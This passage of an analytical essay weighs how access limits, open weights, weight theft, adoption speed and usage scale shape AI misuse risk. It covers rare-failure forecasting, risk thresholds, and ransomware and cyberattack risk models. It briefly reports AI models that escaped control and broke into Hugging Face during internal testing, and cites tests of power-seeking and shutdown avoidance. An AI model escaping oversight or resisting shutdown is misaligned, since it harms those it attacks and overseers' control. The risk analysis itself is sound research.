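**For each actor, the measure should use the earliest date among all the routes open to them.** Making the safeguards eight times as strong would raise the effort to 800 hours, or 20 weeks, so the attacker would not get through until the middle of September. By then the open-weight model would have been available for more than two weeks, and the attacker would download it instead. Strengthening one model's safeguards adds no further delay once another route is faster.

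Theft changes the order in which groups get a capability as well as the length of the gaps between them. If a state stole the weights on 1 February, it would have the capability a month before the selected defenders did. The other dates in the table would stay the same unless the state shared the weights.

### Does limited access lower danger or only delay it?

Toner argues that restrictions can only delay misuse by terrorists and criminals. They need a model with a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice attack a power grid, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Governments could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that an indefinite ban would become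 more invasive and less effective.

She was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes keeping such models from malicious actors by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a similar point about the burden of such controls. It argues that nuclear controls required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

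A competitor can also end the delay early. Bernardi and colleagues expect that as more organisations train capable models, some will release them without safeguards, and that some countries will allow this even if others don't. They cite an estimate that 29 organisations had by 2024 trained models using more computation than GPT-3. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk cover certain closed models but reportedly not open-weight ones.

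Restrictions also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's escaped models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In biology, Bernardi and colleagues warn that filtering out knowledge of viruses could hinder students and scientists who work on disease.

But delay can lower danger if defenders use it. Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, told The Next Web that Delangue's claim was overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. On this view, giving both sides a new capability on the same day favours the gang, even if the hospital would eventually gain as much from it. Toner agrees that some delay is valuable and supports limited efforts to postpone wide availability, but she objects to treating restriction as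 a permanent solution.

Some evidence suggests that defenders use the time. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that newly disclosed software vulnerabilities spiked after Claude Mythos, and it considers the spike a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale. Those flaws stay closed once they are fixed, so the benefit can outlast the restriction.

In October 2026, Epoch reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers find the flaw, and a buffer long enough for developers to write a fix may be too short for every user to install it.

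The case for longer restrictions is stronger where defence is slow or inherently difficult. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer with the best model can often use it to protect others against weaker ones. That may not work in biology, because even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design. Toner's suggestions for biology include vaccines that work against many pathogens and stockpiles of protective equipment, but few of these would be ready within six months. She accepts that the buffer may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive at once.

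Her argument also doesn't apply to the most advanced systems at any given time, which still require enormous data centres. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they could limit how many organisations can train a frontier model. And she doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

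## How quickly does deployment turn capability into effect?

Someone who can use a model and has connected it to the right tools still has to put the system to work. Businesses often take years to do this. If attackers and AI developers took as long, everyone else would have plenty of time to prepare for a dangerous capability.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, even if models keep improving quickly.

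### Why effects might be slow

Their first premise is that better methods, useful products and widespread use are distinct and advance at different speeds. In a slide presentation, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's examples of the three are, respectively, large language models, an AI code editor, and people making simple apps with AI. A sudden improvement in the models doesn't have to cause a sudden change in the other two.

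Turning a method into a product takes longest where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, since better software allows more driving, which produces better data. But that loop took more than two decades because each round had to be safe on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the "capability-reliability gap".

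Organisations then have to change how they work. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further when a decision could seriously harm someone. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, which seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on what doctors already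 knew.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that how fast AI methods improve is a poor guide to how fast AI will have effects, good or bad, because those effects come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many of the limits are outside the AI system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design.

### The boldest users

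The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objects that this argument is based only on the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. (The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and quickly become far more capable.) A hospital deliberates at length before buying a sepsis predictor, but its doctors can use ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

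Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures count people who have used AI at all, not how much they use it or what for. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

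The AI Futures Project doesn't think hours of use are a good measure of importance, since an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in one session. Hours still seem a reasonable guide to effects on the economy as a whole, but the AI Futures Project has the better argument about danger, because one user in one session might be enough to cause serious harm.

The group also doubts that learning from the real world has to be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have needed two decades because they learned inefficiently from data.

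The two sides disagree less about the present than this exchange suggests. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. They expect that until then, automating one part of a job will leave another part as the bottleneck. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They disagree mainly about how soon it could arrive.

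### What the adoption figures measure

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that the share was expected to reach 22% within the following six months.

A firm can count as a user even if it barely uses AI, and 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer functions. But large firms are more likely to use it. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the share of firms using AI from 18% to 32%, and the share reaches 50 to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

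Workers were using AI in 23% of firms, including some that had not officially adopted it. This supports the AI Futures Project's point that people don't wait for their employers to adopt AI.

Surveys of individuals give much higher numbers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies* puts self-reported use of generative AI in the United States, at work or at home, at 62% in May 2026. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. The higher and lower numbers can both be right if many people use AI but few organisations have changed much because of it.

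None of these figures shows whether AI improves the results of the work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but calls the economy-wide evidence early and mixed. In software development, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that AI tools had a much larger effect on coding activity than on later stages. The paper studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

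| Stage | Change with AI tools | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coding activity | up to 180% more | changes that developers save to their code |
| Projects | 50% more | pieces of software that developers work on |
| Releases | 30% more | versions that developers publish |
| Use of apps | no increase | total usage across four app marketplaces |

The project and release figures come from MIT Sloan's summary of the study. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) instead reports a 20% increase in releases from a 741% increase in code written, so the size of the drop depends on the measure.

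Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the work that people still have to do. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose output depends equally on AI work, A, and human work, H, which both start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

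output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises by 180% and H doesn't change, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%. But if new tools also let people do twice as much of the human part, the total gain jumps from 24% to 127%. **Small effects so far therefore don't guarantee small effects later, because removing one bottleneck can release gains that have already built up behind it.**

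### Do attackers face the same delays?

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that attackers don't need to go through slow organisational adoption. The two therefore don't claim that slow adoption protects us from deliberate misuse. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can prepare.

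A company that wants to use AI has to approve the purchase, satisfy its lawyers, retrain its staff and keep its customers' trust. A criminal can ignore most of this, but still needs money, computers and a system that works often enough, and has to avoid getting caught.

How reliable a tool must be depends on the consequences of failure. A hospital couldn't use a tool that worked one time in twenty, but a criminal might, if nobody noticed the failures. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of exposing the attacker, and otherwise has no effect. An attacker who keeps trying has a one in three chance of succeeding before being exposed, or 5 ÷ (5 + 10). If the chance of exposure is only 1%, the chance of succeeding first rises to 5 ÷ 6, or 83%.

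Phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords, usually by email) is close to this second case, because in most cases the sender loses almost nothing when a message fails. An unreliable system would hold back an attacker using a pathogen much more, because each attempt needs materials and laboratory work.

The calculation also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to be outside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing. Email filters and browser warnings don't depend on which model wrote the message, or on whether a model wrote it at all. They reduce the attacker's chance of success and sometimes increase the chance of exposure.

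Defenders usually face the delays that attackers can skip. Narayanan and Kapoor count schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the poorly defended systems, and the organisations that run them have to approve and install new tools like any other. Surveys of business adoption may therefore be better evidence of how slowly defenders will respond than of how slowly attackers will act. If so, slow adoption increases the danger from misuse.

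### Use inside the developer

A developer can use its own model before selling it to anyone. The AI Futures Project points out that AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so hardly anything stops them from using their latest models immediately. Its forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, so slow adoption by other firms would barely change it.

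Adoption surveys provide almost no information about how AI companies use their own models. A survey counts an AI company as one firm no matter how much of its research its models do, and an unreleased model has no customers to survey. If we measure the time to harm from public release, we may start too late. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, so they could do damage without any customer adopting them.

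Internal use still has bottlenecks. Writing code faster doesn't necessarily produce better models faster, because researchers also have to choose experiments, find the computing power to run them and interpret the results. In Asterisk, both sides expect automating part of AI research to speed up the whole process, but not dramatically.

The AI Futures Project expects very rapid gains if AI systems can do all the work of improving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think a lack of real-world data could hold those gains back, but they acknowledge that *AI as Normal Technology* is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve this kind of self-improvement. Both sides agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and they want developers to publish information about new capabilities quickly.

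### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Danger also depends on how many times people use a model. If a failure has probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to a failure that happens once in a million uses.

| Number of uses | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
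| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | more than 99.99% | 10 |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | 1,000 |

A developer that ran 10,000 tests would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain only hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day.

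If 10,000 tests produce no failures, a developer can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

Slow adoption gives little protection against such failures. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers can put a new capability into products with hundreds of millions of users almost instantly. Those users may take years to change how they work, but their queries accumulate from the first day.

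Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to forecast rare failures from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A model that refuses a harmful request today might comply if someone sent the same request thousands of times. The researchers therefore estimate, for each query, the probability p that the model will give a harmful answer. They convert this into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

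log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line gives an estimate of how dangerous the worst query is likely to be in a much larger set. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds halves, from eight to four, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst of 100,000 will have a 1 in 10 chance.

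To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, some as small as 100 queries, this fell to 72%. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries.

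Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of useful instructions. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether an AI system would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, with an average error of about five percentage points.

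A factor of ten is still a wide margin. If the forecast is 1%, the true figure could be 0.1% or 10%, which may be the difference between an acceptable and an unacceptable risk. The researchers also tested forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

The forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the test queries. That may be reasonable for ordinary use, but attackers change their approach when it fails and share what works, so the method could badly underestimate the danger they pose. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with real queries while the model is in use. A developer releasing a model in stages could then check the forecast before each expansion and stop if the worst query was becoming too dangerous.

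## How can capability, access, integration and deployment be combined in one estimate?

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to weigh capability, access, integration and deployment together. Engineers in other dangerous industries handle a similar problem by estimating risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. American aviation regulators, for example, accept failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely only if they happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

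### From capability thresholds to risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the most risk considered acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

Companies that set capability thresholds in 2024 seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. Koessler and her co-authors warn that this can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

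Risk thresholds also let a company compare different dangers. A hacking score and a biology score have no common unit, but the company can estimate the harm from both capabilities in expected deaths or dollars. Without a common unit, it may unknowingly accept far more risk from one capability than from another.

Even so, Koessler and her co-authors don't want companies to rely mainly on risk thresholds yet, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They recommend that a company first decide how much risk it would accept, then work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit, and use that level as a capability threshold for most decisions. To find the level, the company needs a risk model, which sets out the ways a capability could lead to harm and an estimate of how likely each one is.

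The company also has to decide what its limit covers. US rocket launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI company with a separate limit for each kind of attack could stay within every limit and still create more total risk than it meant to accept.

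The estimate also depends on the period over which harm is counted. Twelve months would fit a company's yearly planning, but would leave out harms that need a lot of integration and deployment work, such as those from a biological weapon, which may take several years to develop.

### More dangerous than what?

For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and her co-authors usually prefer to limit marginal risk, the increase in risk that a model causes. The increase has to be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

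The baseline for measuring the increase is less clear. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 1% a year without AI, and five companies release models one after another, each adding 0.1 percentage points. If regulators compare each model with those already available, every company stays within a limit of 0.2 points, but together they raise the risk by half. If regulators compare it with a world without AI instead, the third release breaks the limit, although most of the added risk comes from the first two.

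A company could also count the models it expects its competitors to release, which would make its own model look almost harmless. Koessler and her co-authors point out that every company might then behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

### Estimating the damage from ransomware

The research group SaferAI has built risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the damage from each as

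expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Their most detailed example is about criminal groups of around ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt files, and demand a ransom. They estimate that without AI, 10 such groups would each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to about $102 million a year.

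The estimate of 10 groups comes from multiplying several guesses. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminal teams that rent ransomware from larger gangs, and assume that 200 of them are groups of the right size. They assume that 40% of those 200 attack companies of this size, that 40% of these attackers both steal and encrypt files, and that 29% of the groups left get in by exploiting a software flaw. Less generous assumptions give 1 group, and more generous ones give 40.

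They did check the result against outside data. The result implies that these groups collect roughly $20 million a year in ransoms. If other ransomware criminals earned about the same per person, the total would be about $600 million, and a published estimate for 2024 was $813 million. This supports the ransom estimate, but most of the damage is the cost of recovering from attacks, which this comparison doesn't test.

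Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into steps and multiplying the chances of completing each one, given that the attacker has completed the one before. The chances are 90% for collecting the files, 90% for communicating with the hacked computers and 80% for doing the final damage. Together these give 65%, and the other steps lower the total to 6.4%. AI that helped only with those three steps could raise an attacker's success rate by at most about half.

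The next step is to estimate how AI changes each number. Murray and colleagues tie their estimates to two public tests: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. They asked nine security experts what would happen if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. The ransomware risk model alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight risk models, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, and they repeated this on the ransomware model for comparison.

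Finally, a computer draws a random value from each estimated range and multiplies the values together, repeating this 100,000 times. The table shows the results for ransomware using the AI-generated estimates. The low and high figures contain 90% of the simulated values.

| AI available to attackers | Chance of success | Yearly damage: low | Yearly damage: most common | Yearly damage: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
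| Best models of October 2025 | 0.4% to 15% | $9 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves every task in both tests | 1.3% to 18% | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The earlier $102 million comes from multiplying single best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. The similarity of the two figures therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference.

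The high figure in the first row is about 200 times the low one, and the two rows largely overlap. The ranges may also be too narrow. The imaginary experts gave chances of success close to those the human experts gave, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. For the ransomware model as a whole, the human experts' estimate of the increase in damage was sometimes more than ten times the imaginary experts' estimate.

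AI at the October 2025 level increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models, with the largest proportional increase in phishing by amateurs. Expected damage fell in the other two, which covered espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The imaginary experts sometimes argued that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the fall is probably an artefact. Their ranges were often narrower than the ranges for attacks without AI, which cut off some of the very high values and lowered the average.

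All nine models assume that attackers have full use of the AI system. Murray and colleagues say that they could multiply the result by an attacker's chance of getting unrestricted access, but they leave this out because determined attackers can currently get past most safeguards. This simplification is reasonable for an AI system on public sale, but poor for one that only a few vetted organisations can use. Murray and colleagues also leave out any improvement in defences, reasoning that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

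### Finding the expensive stage

Google DeepMind's framework is used to identify where AI reduces the time, money or skill an attack requires. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in these requirements at stages where they used to be high. For example, finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, which puts complex attacks beyond the reach of many criminals.

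The DeepMind team chose seven typical kinds of attack after studying more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. To find the bottlenecks in each, they used records of real break-ins and asked experts how many resources an attacker needs for each stage. They then test models on those stages, and their framework measures how much time a model saves, how often it succeeds and whether it can repeat the work on many targets. They compare the set of attacks to the basket of goods used to measure inflation.

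An invented example shows why the bottleneck matters. Suppose an attack takes 10 hours of research on the target, 200 hours to find a way in and 40 hours to avoid detection. A model that does the research ten times faster saves 9 of the 250 hours, while one that only halves the time needed to find a way in saves 100.

In March 2025, the team reported that an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, or 22%. With so few challenges, chance alone puts a range of roughly 13% to 35% around that rate. The rate also varied a lot between skills.

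| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and identification | 40% |
| Writing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information about a target | 11% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 6% |

The team concluded that the model did not give attackers any breakthrough ability. The model is now old and often failed because of simple mistakes in its commands, so the levels are a poor guide to today's models. But it did best at avoiding detection, a skill that most tests neglect. Defenders could not have learned from the overall rate of 22% that they should work on spotting intruders who are already inside.

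DeepMind's framework doesn't estimate how many people will attack or how much damage they will do, so it can't replace a risk model like SaferAI's. It could improve such a model, though, because criminals who can carry out the most expensive stage of an attack cheaply will probably attack more often, and other people may start attacking too.

### Two models with the same capability

Adding access and integration to SaferAI's formula lets us compare two ways of releasing a model. All numbers in this example are invented. The two models are equally capable, but the developer publishes the weights of one and offers the other only to vetted users.

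| | Open-weight model | Vetted users only |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that would try to use it this year | 100 | 100 |
| Share that gain access | 90% | 5% |
| Share of those that connect it to working attack tools | 40% | 40% |
| Attempts per group | 50 | 10 |
| Added chance of success per attempt | 2% | 2% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Expected added damage** | **$36 million** | **$0.4 million** |

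With the open-weight model, 36 groups make 1,800 attempts, of which 36 succeed. With the restricted model, two groups make 20 attempts before the developer closes their accounts, and on average fewer than one succeeds. Both models would get the same score on a capability test, but the expected damage from the open-weight model is 90 times as high.

This difference depends on the restricted model staying restricted. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone steals and publishes its weights at the start of the year. Expected damage rises from $0.4 million to about $4 million, and the possible theft accounts for nine-tenths of the new total. Protecting the weights would then reduce expected damage much more than stricter vetting would.

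The result also depends on what else is available. If criminals can already download an equally good model, releasing either of these adds very little damage.

The factors are also not independent. The few groups that get past the vetting are probably more skilled than the rest. If 80% instead of 40% of them could connect the model to working tools, the damage from the restricted model would double. Each percentage should therefore describe the groups that remain after the previous step, not criminals in general.

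### When the estimate is a date

Delays combine differently from probabilities. Suppose an attacker needs two months to gain access to a model, six to build software around it, nine to obtain equipment and three to prepare the attack. If each step has to wait for the one before, the delays add up to 20 months. If the attacker builds the software while waiting for the equipment, the total is 14 months, because only the longer of those two steps adds to the total. In that case, an AI agent that could write all the software in a day would not shorten the total.

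One blocked step can also stop an attack, however good the model and software are. For example, every supplier may refuse to sell the equipment.

Average delays can mislead in both directions. Suppose the software and the equipment are each equally likely to take four months or eight. Each takes six on average, but both will be ready after four months only a quarter of the time, so the average wait for both is seven. With ten independent attackers in this position, however, there is a 94% chance that at least one will have both after four months. **The delay for a typical attacker can therefore be much longer than the delay before the first attack.**

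A date worked out this way differs from the time on the AI Safety Clock, which is published by IMD, a Swiss business school, and expresses the danger from AI as minutes to midnight. The clock is a composite based on judgement. Its minutes don't measure time, so nobody can add a delay to them or compare them with the time a government needs to respond.

### What official texts ask assessors to count

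Official texts generally call for more than a capability score but leave the calculation to the assessor. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting.

The European Union's AI Act, in its article on codes of practice for general-purpose AI, requires measures against systemic risk to be proportionate and to take account of the severity and probability of harm, but it doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that companies define how much risk they will tolerate, but Koessler and her co-authors found that it gives little guidance on how to do so. According to CSIS, NIST's separate guidance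 on misuse uses marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to that from the tools an actor already has.

CSIS's own list of six things to measure is more specific. Neither of the two methods described above covers all of them fully.

| CSIS's item | Murray and colleagues (SaferAI) | Rodriguez and colleagues (DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|
| The harm and its threshold | yearly damage in dollars, with no limit set | type of attack, with no total for damage |
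| The actor and what it already has | five grades, from amateurs to leading states | what each stage has cost attackers so far |
| The bottleneck that AI weakens | change in the chance of success at each step | the starting point for the tests |
| Change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise needed | attackers, attempts and success rates | time, success rate, repeatability and expertise |
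| Human help and physical limits that remain | only as success rates below 100% | partly, as stages where the model fails |
| Whether AI also helps defenders | left out | where to strengthen defences |

### Should capability alone be the trigger?

The main practical argument for a capability threshold is that testers can check it before release, while the developer can still change its plans. Access, integration and deployment mostly come later, often where nobody can see them, and by then the developer can't take back any weights it has published. These later steps can also be much shorter than expected, as they were in the Hugging Face break-in.

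The invented example gives another reason to use capability alone to decide when a developer must protect its weights. Suppose the developer will accept $10 million of expected damage a year. The restricted model stays within that limit as long as the chance of a published theft is below 27%. Nobody could estimate that chance precisely enough to tell 20% from 35%, but testers could establish fairly well what thieves could do with the model.

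It makes less sense to decide who may use a model by capability alone. A rule that banned both models in the example would prevent $36 million of damage from one and only $0.4 million from the other, and it would also take the second model away from vetted defenders.

A capability threshold can also miss danger. An open-weight model might add only a 1% chance of success, half as much as the models in the example, but come with a ready-made attack program. If 90% of the groups with access can get it working, and each makes 100 attempts, the expected damage is $81 million. A threshold set between the two levels of capability would allow this model but stop a more capable, less harmful one.

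A capability score also gives little guidance on which barrier to protect. CSIS wants safeguards to target the barrier that AI is weakening, for instance by restricting access to strong hacking models or screening orders for synthetic DNA. In a model that multiplies factors, halving any one of them halves the estimated damage, so the developer can look for the easiest one to halve.

### The charge of false precision

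A critic could object that the $36 million figure is six guesses multiplied together, and so is less certain than it looks. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors were independent, the true figure could easily be anywhere from $2 million to over $500 million. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and a range as wide as theirs for ransomware would be little help in checking whether a model is within a limit.

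But anyone who sets a capability threshold has to make similar guesses. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that no existing hacking test links its scores to particular threats, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. A company that calls one score safe and another dangerous must therefore be making assumptions about who would misuse the model and how often they would succeed. Experts can challenge those assumptions much more easily if the company publishes them along with the threshold, for example by arguing that 40% is too high for integration.

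Comparisons are also more reliable than totals. The factor of 90 between the two invented models depends only on access and the number of attempts. Errors in the other four rows cancel out as long as they affect both models equally. A developer that did not know whether the open-weight model would cause $5 million or $500 million of damage could still be fairly confident that restricting the model would prevent most of that damage.

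A more serious problem is that companies have an incentive to produce low estimates, and multiplying factors makes low estimates easy to produce. A company that reduced each of six figures by 20% would cut the total by almost three-quarters, and no single figure would look unreasonable. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps, so that no assessor can aim for a particular total. Regulators could also check the estimates, though they would need a lot of expertise to do it well.

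Their advice to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds would also lead to different capability thresholds for different kinds of release. With the invented figures and a limit of $10 million a year, the developer could accept these levels of capability:

| Type of release | Highest acceptable added chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Open weights | 0.56% |
| Vetted users, with a 10% chance of a published theft | 5% |
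| Vetted users, with no chance of theft | 50% |

Testers would still have to work out which test score corresponds to a 5% chance of success against a real company. For now, that depends on expert judgement. The experts SaferAI consulted disagreed most about what the hardest tasks would mean for the number of attackers and the damage they do.
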